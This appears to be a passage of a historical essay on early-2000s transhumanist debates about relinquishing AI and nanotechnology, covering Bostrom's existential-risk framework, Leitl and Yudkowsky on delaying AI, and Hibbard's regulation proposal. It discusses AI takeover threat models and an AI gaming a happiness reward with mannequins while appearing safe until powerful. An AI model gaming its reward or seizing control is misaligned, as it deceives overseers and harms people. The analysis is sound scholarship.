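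McGinnis was less convincing when he wrote that a substantial possibility of friendly AI could "dissolve" the threat to humanity, because somebody else might still build an unfriendly one first. He argued that an AI was more likely to be indifferent to people than malevolent, and that programmers could fix this by making it take account of human values. Yudkowsky had spent a book-length work trying to solve that problem. McGinnis's grants might have paid more people to work on it, but because they were also supposed to advance AI, they might equally have left less time to solve it.

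## How did Bostrom turn the reply to Joy into a rule about the order of technologies?

Nick Bostrom agreed with Joy that new technologies might destroy humanity, and with Joy's critics that some developers would evade a ban. He concluded that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this policy differential technological development. He had presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and he thanks Joy for discussions in the acknowledgements.

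### What counts as an existential disaster

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A recession and a genocide are both local, but the victims of a genocide do not recover. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with something it could not recover from. Bostrom defined this as an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

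He thought these risks needed separate treatment because people have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error, and nobody can learn from extinction. He divided the possible disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
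- **Crunches:** human life continues, but people permanently lose the chance to become posthuman, meaning to gain much greater abilities and much longer lives. A world government that stopped progress for good would cause a crunch.
- **Shrieks:** people or machines reach a posthuman state, but it is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One selfish mind might take over, for example.
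- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value, perhaps because competition eliminates anyone who spends resources on play.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just above engineered plagues, and accidental gray goo came sixth. He offered the ranking as a tentative basis for discussion.

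### Did the definition settle the case against Joy?

Joy's proposal had no end date. If humanity gave up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for good, probably nobody would ever become posthuman, and Bostrom would call that a crunch. He wrote that without technology the chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". This follows from his definition of existential risk, under which even a billion years of healthy, peaceful, unenhanced human life would count as an existential disaster.

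Joy feared that robots would replace humanity, so he might have called the same future a success. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the dominant definition of existential risk depends on values that do not represent most people: utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Bostrom didn't hide these values. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of existential risk, Beard and Torres describe the field's first wave as explicitly transhumanist.

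The definition does beg the question, then, if it is used as an argument against permanent relinquishment. But Bostrom's case doesn't need it. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking. His main objection to a ban was that nobody could enforce it, which even someone who doesn't mind a crunch can accept. The definition also leaves room for temporary bans and for bans on particular designs, and Joy had only asked for limits on "certain" technologies.

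In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) later argued that permanent stagnation would be a great loss. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there could be about 10¹⁶ more human lives. If future minds ran on computers and spread through space, the total could be equivalent to at least 10⁵² ordinary lives. If humanity stagnated, nearly all of those lives would never exist. This argument will persuade people who think the value of creating happy lives is proportional to their number, but Joy had never said he believed that.

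His other reason requires less agreement about ethics. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should keep their options open and try to become wiser before committing themselves. This counts equally against an irreversible ban and against letting machines irreversibly replace people, so Joy could have used it too. Bostrom also conceded that it is "on no account a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad". By 2019 his position was close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, still called a general halt to technology an existential catastrophe, but thought it sensible to forgo "particularly perilous directions", such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply.

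### A 25 percent risk and the maxipok rule

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion. One way to reach such a figure is to estimate each danger separately and add up the results, but he published no such sum. He also discussed several indirect arguments:

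- Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, which might mean that most destroy themselves. Bostrom thought this said little about humanity's chances, because the rare step could be an earlier one, such as the origin of life.
- The doomsday argument infers from how early in history people now live that there may not be many later generations. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to apply it to humanity's actual situation.
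- His own simulation argument implies, among other possibilities, that civilisations like ours almost never reach a posthuman stage.
- People may underestimate dull ways of dying out because films and novels rarely show them, though he found the research on biases in judging risk ambiguous.

These arguments give little reason to prefer 25 percent to 10 or 50. Bostrom also gave no time period for the figure, and it covers crunches, shrieks and whimpers as well as extinction, so readers cannot compare it directly with the 30 percent that Joy quoted from Leslie. In 2013 he reported that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for the century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and that these too relied heavily on judgement. However, the case for his policy would hold at a much lower risk than 25 percent. He thought even a 1 percent risk would deserve very serious attention because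 so much was at stake.

Bostrom derived a rule of thumb called maxipok from the size of the stakes: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. In the dispute with Joy, More had weighed the cures that people would forgo against the danger of extinction. But under maxipok the cures hardly count unless they affect the chance of disaster, so Bostrom needed a safety reason for wanting any technology sooner. He considered More's concern for people who would die waiting, and wrote that if a desirable future has to include most people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity 80 years later would be a disaster. He left that ethical question open.

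*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok. Caring only about existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, but people can also improve the long-term future in other ways. This matters for relinquishment because a world that kept strict limits on AI might be fairly good without being the best possible, and maxipok has no category for such a result between "okay" and "disaster". A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an essay on the same theme, correctly replied that Bostrom had offered only a rule of thumb, but a rule of thumb can still mislead people in cases it fits badly.

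### Changing the order instead of banning the technology

Bostrom thought that somebody would probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so a ban could hardly prevent every violation if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. Some bans can work well enough despite violations. Governments can tolerate a little smuggling of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because small amounts do little damage. But a single release of a nanomachine that replicates in the wild could kill everyone. Bans are therefore least reliable for some of the technologies Joy most wanted to ban.

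People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps which one comes first. Bostrom wanted people to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could attack.

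A slowdown can work where a ban would not, because it can succeed even if some people ignore it. Suppose a weapon is 10 years away and the defence against it is 15 years away, which leaves five years without protection. If restrictions that some people evade delay the weapon by three years, and extra money brings the defence forward by two, both arrive in year 13, and the weapon never exists without a defence.

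This policy combined slowing dangerous technologies, a weak form of what Joy wanted, with speeding up defences, More's main recommendation. Unlike More, Bostrom did not want open societies to speed up all technologies. He thought research that helps attackers and defenders equally was neutral for security, unless "countries we identify as responsible" did it and so increased their lead. That exception is risky, since rival countries will usually each identify themselves as the responsible one.

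### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence early

Bostrom thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it would help against many other dangers. It could advise governments, and it could develop nanotechnological defences quickly, so people would spend less time exposed to dangerous replicators. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence anyway, and that getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. He put the conclusion most clearly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

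An illustration with invented numbers makes the argument easier to check. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of existential disaster. Nanotechnology carries a 30 percent risk if it comes first, but only 5 percent if a superintelligence is already there to help. The chances of surviving both are then:

- AI first: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 percent
- nanotechnology first: 0.70 × 0.80 = 56 percent

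With these numbers, no amount of extra safety research could justify developing nanotechnology before AI. Even if the research made AI perfectly safe, that order would give only a 70 percent chance of survival.

The result can change if nanotechnology is less dangerous. If its risk when it comes first is 10 percent, AI first still gives 76 percent, and nanotechnology first gives 72 percent (0.90 × 0.80) as long as the AI risk stays at 20 percent. But if researchers used the extra time to cut the AI risk below about 15.6 percent, nanotechnology first would become the better order, since 0.90 × 0.844 is about 76 percent. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" therefore conflict, and Bostrom did not say how much delay the care would justify.

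Bostrom allowed one exception. Nanotechnology might need to come first if it were important to reach superintelligence by improving uploads (human minds copied from brains into computers) rather than by programming an AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. An upload would at least start with human values. But Bostrom also listed a takeover by one self-improving upload among his shrieks, so he did not regard this route as safe.

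By late 2026 AI had become very capable and nobody had built Drexler's assembler, so the world was getting AI first without anyone planning it. Nanotechnological war is now a poor reason to hurry AI, though engineered plagues might still be a good one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs the same trade-off using two kinds of risk. Creating a new technology brings a one-off "step risk", while a "state risk", such as an asteroid impact, lasts as long as people remain exposed to it. Because AI is probably the largest step risk, delaying it another year might reduce the total risk even if nobody could delay the other technologies. Delaying it for centuries probably would not, because AI safety research would bring diminishing gains and somebody might create self-replicating nanotechnology in the meantime.

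### Regulation, surveillance and force

Bostrom disagreed with the libertarians about who should control the order of technologies. He thought markets would supply too little protection from existential risk, so he wanted countries to share the cost through an international framework. He also recommended developing surveillance technology "as vigorously as possible", partly because it would make regulation easier to enforce. He knew that dictators could use it too, and wanted citizens to be able to monitor the surveillance agencies.

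His most far-reaching proposal concerned military force. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler. Dangerous replicators are much easier to make than a reliable defence, designs for them may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. Bostrom thought that somebody would eventually destroy the biosphere unless governments stopped the assembler from spreading until defences were ready. Governments could still allow assemblers, but they would have to strictly limit their use and monitor everyone. Countries that refused to join would face persuasion, then pressure and finally an attack, even if they had not used violence. Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty was "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. He thought the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation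 to the people of the country they attacked.

This is harsher than anything in Joy's essay, which relied on treaties, inspectors and scientists' consciences. It also weakens the claim that worldwide restrictions are impossible. If a coalition could stop every other country from getting assemblers in an emergency, perhaps it could also enforce some of the limits Joy wanted. Bostrom could reasonably reply that controlling one device for a few years is much easier than controlling whole fields of research for ever. But his restrictions would have to last until the defences worked, and nobody could know in advance how long that would take.

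The greater danger is that a government might be wrong or might be lying. If, for example, five powerful states each had a 10 percent chance of mistakenly concluding that a rival's laboratory threatened the world, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would make this mistake would be about 41 percent. Cremer and Kemp list the dangers of exceptional actions to prevent catastrophe among the main problems for the study of existential risk. Bostrom came to share some of this worry. In 2013 he warned that people could exploit speculative fears to justify "self-serving aggressive action", oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and that this might increase existential risk. He added that a global system strong enough to monitor everyone could become a permanent tyranny.

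Bostrom's later writing drew the same criticism. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues against his case for surveillance and global government. A commenter defended him by saying that he considered mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions. That condition narrows the claim, but governments would have to build the surveillance system before they knew whether the condition held.

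### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

Differential technological development requires predicting what a technology will do. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could keep the useful and harmful parts apart. In a passage quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he wrote that technologies and the sciences behind them are too intertwined, and that any separation would probably "diffuse into nothing in a decade".

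Bostrom's own paper contains a good example of the problem. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones, and then published the work. A funder looking for dangerous research would probably not have suspected a project on mouse contraception.

Anders Sandberg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 1997 about nanotechnological sieges, collected further cases in *Differential Technology Development*. He recounts that Soviet military censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible.

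Sandberg concluded that prediction is unreliable but not hopeless. It works best when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell long before 1945 that a nuclear weapon would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, similarly found that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable". Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie, which would help both defenders and anyone looking for a weapon.

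Sandberg's criteria support some of Bostrom's recommendations much better than others. A vaccine or a disease sensor acts directly on the danger, so people can judge it fairly confidently. Sandberg thought the approach was less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to foresee. Bostrom wanted to promote superintelligence, information technology and surveillance, which are all general-purpose, so the policy is weakest for the technologies he hoped to gain most from.

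Even a correct prediction is useless if nobody can change when a technology arrives. Sandberg found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. In 1995, for example, countries agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop something cheaply and many people want it, as with recreational drugs. But research and commercial development, Sandberg noticed, are easier to discourage than the use of a finished technology, because scientists need funding and companies fear lawsuits. This supports Bostrom's view that people can delay a technology even if they cannot prevent it.

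Speeding up a protective technology is often easier than banning a dangerous one, because a ban fails if one laboratory out of a hundred goes ahead, while a protective project needs only one willing funder. Sandberg's clearest example was quantum-resistant encryption, which researchers began developing before any quantum computer could break the older kind. In the 2020s some technologists started a programme to promote such defences, which they called defensive accelerationism.

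Bostrom acknowledged in 2019 that the policy might fail against some dangers. If attack remains easier than defence even when both technologies are mature, a better order only postpones the disaster. The policy also gives little guidance when nobody can tell the protective technologies from the dangerous ones. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers a different reason for caution in that case. Expanding a technology slowly gives people time to learn how dangerous it is and to develop remedies, and harms may be harder to repair once the technology is widely used. A government that followed this advice would slow a powerful new technology because it did not yet know the risks, which is closer to Joy's caution than to Bostrom's hope of getting superintelligence early.

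## Did any transhumanist want AI itself held back?

A minority of transhumanists did. The most persistent was Eugene Leitl, a member of the Extropians' email list, who wanted nobody to build a self-improving AI until people were less vulnerable to it. In 2000 he said he would bomb a project that threatened everyone. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought a ban was impossible, but argued in 2003 that governments should strictly regulate the most powerful AI. Yudkowsky, the main opponent of both men, thought their proposals would make a catastrophe more likely.

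### Uploads before AI

In September 2000, a list member asked how to make sure that AIs stayed friendly. Leitl (2000) answered in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that he knew of no method. He thought the only thing that might work was to wait for mature uploads before breeding AIs by directed evolution. He proposed that humanity slow the transition, raise as many people as possible to posthuman ability, and then stop holding the transition back.

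The following May, Leitl explained why he expected AI to arrive before uploads if nobody intervened. Computers were improving much faster than programmers' ability to use them, which left more and more computing power idle. Somebody could breed an AI that used this power far better and release it on the network, where it might kill people as a side effect of its growth. Uploads would take longer because engineers would have to imitate the brain neuron by neuron, without understanding its design. The first uploads would also run far more slowly than an AI evolved on the same hardware, so he considered them less dangerous.

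Leitl agreed with Joy's critics that relinquishment doesn't work, "at least not sustainably". He wanted to speed up some technologies and inhibit others, much as Bostrom proposed about seven months later. But they applied this principle to AI differently, since Bostrom wanted superintelligence early and Leitl wanted it late.

Leitl's plan was awkward for him because he was working towards molecular circuitry, which he thought uploads would need. Yudkowsky asked whether he hadn't just said that laboratories doing such work should be nuked. Leitl compared molecular circuitry to recombinant DNA, which can help to treat leukaemia or to make a biological weapon, and admitted that it would also be "very handy" for superhuman AI. The comparison is a fair defence of his research, but it doesn't justify his timetable. If uploads need more computing power than AI does, AI will be easy to build for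 years before uploads are ready, and the restrictions would have to hold throughout that time.

### Would force make anyone safer?

Leitl had written that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if the threat was convincing. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people who had managed to build an AI. Yudkowsky expected that one group would create one mind, and that this mind would create the Singularity. He thought voting and laws made sense when people deal with one another repeatedly, but that creating this mind was a single engineering decision and the best available course was to trust the engineer. In a second message that day, he wrote that coercion would only make the situation worse, and added, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope."

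Leitl replied that a mistake by him would kill some researchers, while a mistake by them would kill everybody. On this reasoning, a strike that killed 100 people to protect six billion would save lives on average if the project had more than a one in 60 million chance of killing everyone. That threshold is so low that almost any laboratory people feared might meet it.

Yudkowsky's reply centred on this. He argued that if Leitl could kill researchers he considered dangerous, then people who distrusted uploads could kill upload researchers, and Yudkowsky could kill Leitl for slowing AI in favour of nanotechnology. He also pointed out that a mistaken strike could lead to far more deaths than the researchers' own, because the AI they were building might have saved everyone from gray goo.

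Leitl answered that he would also strike credible developers of gray goo, and that he would want a second, third and fourth opinion before acting, though he accepted that there would still be errors. He also wanted to settle as many people as possible away from Earth, but conceded that this would not protect them from a superintelligence. This does not resolve Yudkowsky's objection, because people disagreed about which projects could destroy the world, and Leitl did not say whose opinion would count. Bostrom later argued for pre-emptive force too, but he at least left the decision to governments.

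Samantha Atkins, another list member, also rejected violence but did not share Yudkowsky's confidence in the engineer. Atkins expected many teams to try to build a superintelligence and asked why a well-meaning one would get there first. This was a serious problem for Yudkowsky, who told the economist Robin Hanson that if humanity had to trust a thousand teams to create a thousand AIs, "we'd be doomed". Yudkowsky thought perhaps 80 percent of AI researchers meant well, compared with 70 percent of people in the street, but he was much less sure of their competence. His case against politics therefore depended on there being only one decisive AI, because many AIs would mean repeating the decision, and he accepted that repeated decisions are a reason to have laws.

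By early October Leitl was proposing something milder, that legislatures and governments impose a temporary "culling" of the most dangerous lines of research. Atkins objected that a policy built on fear could have very nasty consequences, especially if most people had not agreed to it and its goal was unclear. She would accept some safeguards, but only after people had exhausted more positive approaches. When Leitl suggested finding brilliant but pathological people early and locking them up, she replied that sane people also make extremely dangerous decisions. Like Max More, she wanted people to become superintelligent themselves instead of creating a separate superintelligence.

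Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, told Leitl that the argument was pointless because no "Turing Police" existed to stop AI research. Leitl thought perhaps there should be one, but said that he was no good at politics and that the threat was at least two to three decades away. He added that the debate had driven him to a position he would never have imagined holding before.

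### Would replacement by machines be bad?

The programmer Hal Finney thought Leitl was far too sure of himself. Finney listed what had to be true before an attempt to breed a self-improving AI would end in disaster:

- The process produces an AI at all.
- The AI does not get stuck while improving itself.
- It wants to wipe out humanity.
- It succeeds.
- This is a bad thing.

Finney doubted that self-improvement would continue smoothly. A more intelligent brain would also be more complex, and if its complexity grew faster than its intelligence, each improvement would be harder than the last. He also thought an AI might find people useful, and that superior intelligence would not guarantee victory.

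These doubts are a better argument against bombing a laboratory than against caution. If each of the first four assumptions had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the risk of extinction would still be about 6 percent. Leitl's fear also didn't depend on the third assumption, since he expected people to die as a side effect.

Finney's last item was a moral question. He thought it would be worse for mindless goo to wipe out humanity than for a curious, exploring superintelligence to replace it. He suggested that such a replacement "may not be entirely evil", though he did not say that it should happen.

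Others on the list had gone further. *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*, posted on 13 March 2000, answered a member who predicted that many Extropians would reject Joy's belief that the end of humanity can and should be prevented. The reply described Moravec's view that robots and AIs are humanity's "Mind Children", and that their succeeding us would be no more tragic than our biological children succeeding us. Its writer thought that opposing AI because it might be better at surviving sounded like "mindless genetic programming" and needed a better justification. The post shows that some Extropians accepted succession by machines, but it doesn't show how many did.

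Samantha Atkins called the destruction of humanity "as bad as it gets" and wanted people to be transformed instead. She asked how anyone could step outside humanity to judge its end acceptable. Hanson replied that AIs could be preferable under any ethics that values something besides human DNA. He later compared AIs to children, foreigners and animals, whom people can benefit from helping because they care about them.

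Leitl answered, "Our children won't eat us, AIs possibly could." He thought AIs that developed slowly would have a reason to return people's kindness, but to AIs that developed fast, people would be only raw material. He recommended caution until somebody knew which would happen. Hanson agreed to be cautious, though he expected AIs to develop slowly enough.

Hanson was right that minds can matter whatever they are made of. That justifies treating AIs well, but not letting them kill people who are already alive. Moravec's comparison of AIs to children leaves out Leitl's fear that AIs would kill us, since children usually outlive their parents without killing them. The comparison also assumes that our successors would be curious and conscious, which nobody could guarantee of a program bred only to use computers efficiently.

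### "Hold the horses until we're ready"

In April 2001 Leitl wrote that Joy was "right on the money" about AI, but he asked researchers only to "hold the horses until we're ready", not to relinquish it permanently. Yudkowsky answered with the comparison of risks described earlier. He also refused to accept a delay unless Leitl explained why it would reduce the danger in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it.

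Leitl said people would be "ready" when they were less vulnerable, mainly because they had become uploads. He admitted that this might fail too, since the first uploads could grow impatient and abandon everyone else. He even considered uploading people who refused, then giving them a day or two to decide whether to go on living.

They argued again in June 2002. Leitl wanted fewer experiments with self-improving AI, and more technologies that made people less vulnerable. Ames (2002), another list member, called limiting experiments totally impractical because there were millions of computers around the world. Leitl treated enforcement as a separate question, but Yudkowsky called it "the crux of the entire issue" and again expected a slowdown to hold back universities and democracies before armies and rogue states. When Yudkowsky pressed him for a concrete alternative, Leitl said he had no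 specific scenario. Yudkowsky won this part of the argument, because a delay helps only if somebody can bring it about without giving the lead to more careless people.

### Hibbard's case for politics

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, also hoped for a safe Singularity. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental mistake by leaving out politics. He expected researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations to build the most powerful AIs, on $5 billion computers instead of $5,000 ones. He expected companies to build AIs that pursued profit, and governments to build AIs that pursued political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement and a regulatory agency could make them protect everyone's interests.

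Yudkowsky replied that the danger was accidents, not conflicts of interest. He thought anyone who understood AI well enough to give it a chosen set of values could also give it values that represented humanity fairly. People without that understanding would lose control of their AI whatever values they tried to give it, so they would only be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

Hibbard was right about who would own the computers. Yudkowsky had a good point about accidents, but conflicts of interest can cause accidents if organisations neglect safety to get ahead of one another. Hibbard argued this on 26 May, writing that even well-meaning institutions might compromise safety for "mildly selfish motives". He thought prohibition was technically impossible and put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1, though he did not show how he reached that figure.

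Goertzel thought much of the disagreement was about speed. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give the public time to demand regulation. He considered regulation counterproductive until somebody achieved a breakthrough. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that improved itself so fast that there would be no time to regulate it. AI systems of the 2020s improved over several years in public view, which so far fits Hibbard's forecast better, but a later system could still improve suddenly.

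### One specific regulation

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that Hibbard believed would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said every other supporter of AI regulation had failed this challenge.

Hibbard answered on 29 May with a draft rule, after admitting he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. The rule covered any machine that learned and could do more than a set number of operations per second, which he guessed might be 10¹⁵. The machine's only initial reward would have to be human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to do whatever increased that happiness.

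In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, apart from exempt applications with no danger of becoming intelligent. Powerful chips would detect when someone had joined them into a large cluster and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and an international body would coordinate inspections under a treaty. In the looser version, private projects could get licences, but their design teams would include inspectors, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying.

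Hibbard acknowledged gaps in his proposal, such as somebody reaching human-level intelligence with far less computing power, or Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles. His numbers also dated quickly. A single data-centre chip of the mid-2020s can do more than 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so regulators would have had to keep raising the limit. But the basic idea was practical, because large computers and chip factories are hard to hide.

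The reward was a much worse idea. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy it by drugging people, or by filling the world with tiny mannequins that looked happy. He said the AI would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent AI would learn that happiness involves family, freedom and friends. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Later, in *Reply to AIRisk*, he called it contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

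That reply confuses what an AI knows with what it wants. An AI could know that a mannequin isn't happy and still make mannequins if they earned the reward. A better recognition program might reject mannequins, but the AI would then have a reason to look for another imitation that the program accepted.

Hibbard therefore met the literal challenge, since he named a fairly specific rule and believed it would help, but he did not show that it would. The rule would have required every powerful AI to have the same reward, which could have forced careful developers to use a dangerous design. Computing limits, licences and inspections without the compulsory reward would have been a stronger answer.

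### Who had to prove what?

Leitl thought anyone attempting something so dangerous had to prove it was safe, and that he was "not required to prove anything". Yudkowsky refused to play "burden-of-proof tennis" and pointed out that Leitl was the one proposing a new restriction. Both were partly right, because the ban and the AI each needed justifying.

Yudkowsky demanded more of his opponents than he could offer himself. In the same exchange with Hibbard, he called his own theory "confessedly incomplete" and said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write the guidelines themselves. In 2000 he had told Leitl that he would launch an AI only after watching its behaviour and finding it clearly more altruistic than its programmers. He warned that Hibbard's AI would appear to work until it could replace people, and that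 objection also applies to his own test.

His challenge was a fair test of Hibbard's draft but a poor argument against regulation in general. A rule only has to be better than no rule, and if one critic cannot write a good one, somebody else may do it later. Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has tried to do so in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that if he were inclined to regulate, he would prohibit Hibbard's design because it was "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Yudkowsky could have objected that officials would fail to recognise the design or would ban the wrong one. But if he was right that the design would always kill everyone, even a partly effective ban might have improved humanity's chances.

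## How separate were the three camps?

The camps overlapped a good deal. Their members argued on the same email lists and sat on the same boards, and almost all of them thought Joy's proposal would fail. They disagreed most about what governments should do. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the two leading risk-focused transhumanists, took opposite sides on that question.

### The quarrel of January 2002

On 6 January 2002, James Hughes invited the Extropians' list to comment on *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), an essay he had prepared for an academic conference the previous November. He argued that transhumanism had grown out of white, male, affluent American internet culture and had taken on a militant version of its libertarianism. He also claimed that Extropians generally dismissed the risk of catastrophe, either as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. He linked this to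 their belief in the Singularity, which he called a "techno-Rapture". He wrote that, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action, which appealed to libertarians, and that it would raise up a technically skilled elite and most likely wipe out everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied within two hours, asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He described the people who took the Singularity seriously as an "entirely separate" part of transhumanism that included progressives such as Ben Goertzel and the Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick. In the same reply, he claimed to have had the most worried outlook in the 1997 debate. He also objected that Hughes attributed the idea of the Singularity to religious longing without answering the technical arguments for it. He pointed out that people had believed in winged angels long before the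 Wright brothers, and that this was no evidence against aeroplanes.

Yudkowsky's group had its own interests and email list, but it shared many of its people with the Extropians. Both he and Broderick had argued on the Extropians' list for years. Yudkowsky was right that his institute existed to influence the Singularity, but "entirely separate" was an exaggeration.

Hughes soon admitted he wished he had paid more attention to the institute's "good work" before writing. He had not studied it because he found no explicit political viewpoint there. Yudkowsky agreed that it had none, because he regarded human politics as "a temporary means to a transhuman end". Hughes still saw a religious pattern, but he made a large concession by comparing Yudkowsky to believers who think they must build the kingdom of heaven through hard work rather than wait for a rapture.

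Max More found Hughes's essay "slanted for obvious purposes". For example, it quoted a European transhumanist who found a European conference more refined than the Extropians' list. More replied that people are always more refined in person than by email, and that the writer had never attended an Extropian conference. He was friendlier the next day, when he defended Hughes against a list member who had called Hughes a Bolshevik. More said his own views often sounded libertarian but were "more pragmatic". Two weeks later he explained that Extropian principles suited libertarian views extremely well but did not require them, and that they excluded only "highly statist views".

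Vita-More disputed the phrase "white, male, affluent" by naming early transhumanists, including the futurist FM-2030, who was of Iranian background and born in Belgium, and herself, who had been a Green and a Democrat. She described More as British, "not affluent" and a former supporter of Friends of the Earth. Her examples show that the founders were varied, but they give little information about their followers. In a poll of the mailing list a few weeks later, more than 80 percent of respondents were male. "Affluent" fit less well, since 30 percent earned less than $10,000 a year and 24 percent earned $100,000 or more.

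### Was Hughes right about the Extropians?

Hughes softened part of the attack in his March 2002 revision. In January he had traced the Singularity idea to religious hopes for the end of the world. Now he wrote that belief in the Singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among movements of this kind, though visions of apocalypse helped make it popular. He kept the claims that Extropians dismissed catastrophe and that the Singularity needed no collective action.

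Hughes's claim about catastrophe does not fit the list's best-known writers. More had called for measures against runaway AI in his reply to Joy, and Eugene Leitl had campaigned on the list itself to hold AI back. Hughes could more accurately have accused More of taking the dangers seriously and then recommending the faster progress he already wanted. His claim about the movement's campaigning is better supported. He quoted Greg Burch telling the 2001 Extropian conference that transhumanists were "completely encircled" by religious, Green and socialist opponents. Transhumanists who shared that view had little reason to publicise their own doubts.

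More also worried about a secular rapture. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, an exchange published in February 2002, he warned of "Passive Singularitarians" who would treat the Singularity as salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future. Some enthusiasts for longer life, he thought, were apparently already neglecting diet and exercise because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. More expected a rapid surge of progress, probably around the middle of the century, but thought it would take "vast amounts of hard work". He also thought people might destroy the human race first, for example through biological warfare. In 2000 he had called genetic engineering an insignificant danger, so he seems to have become more worried about biological dangers.

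Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, but he also argued that stopping technological progress was "essentially impossible" and that two world wars had not slowed the underlying trends. In June, Yudkowsky (2002) complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil wanted only to predict the Singularity and met any suggestion of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". This was unfair, since Kurzweil had proposed regulatory oversight and giving up particular dangerous designs. But Hughes had made much the same complaint about the Extropians, so the attitude he identified worried people in every camp.

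### How members described their politics

After the first replies to his essay, Hughes thought that vocal libertarians might now be a minority on the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky told him they were not, and the poll of February and March 2002 supports Yudkowsky. Hughes reported that 56 percent of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance", 18 percent were liberal or left-wing in the American sense, 5 percent were conservative or moderate, and 7 percent were apolitical. Another 15 percent chose "Other". Hughes described this group as mostly supporters of a minimal state, which would make the libertarian majority larger.

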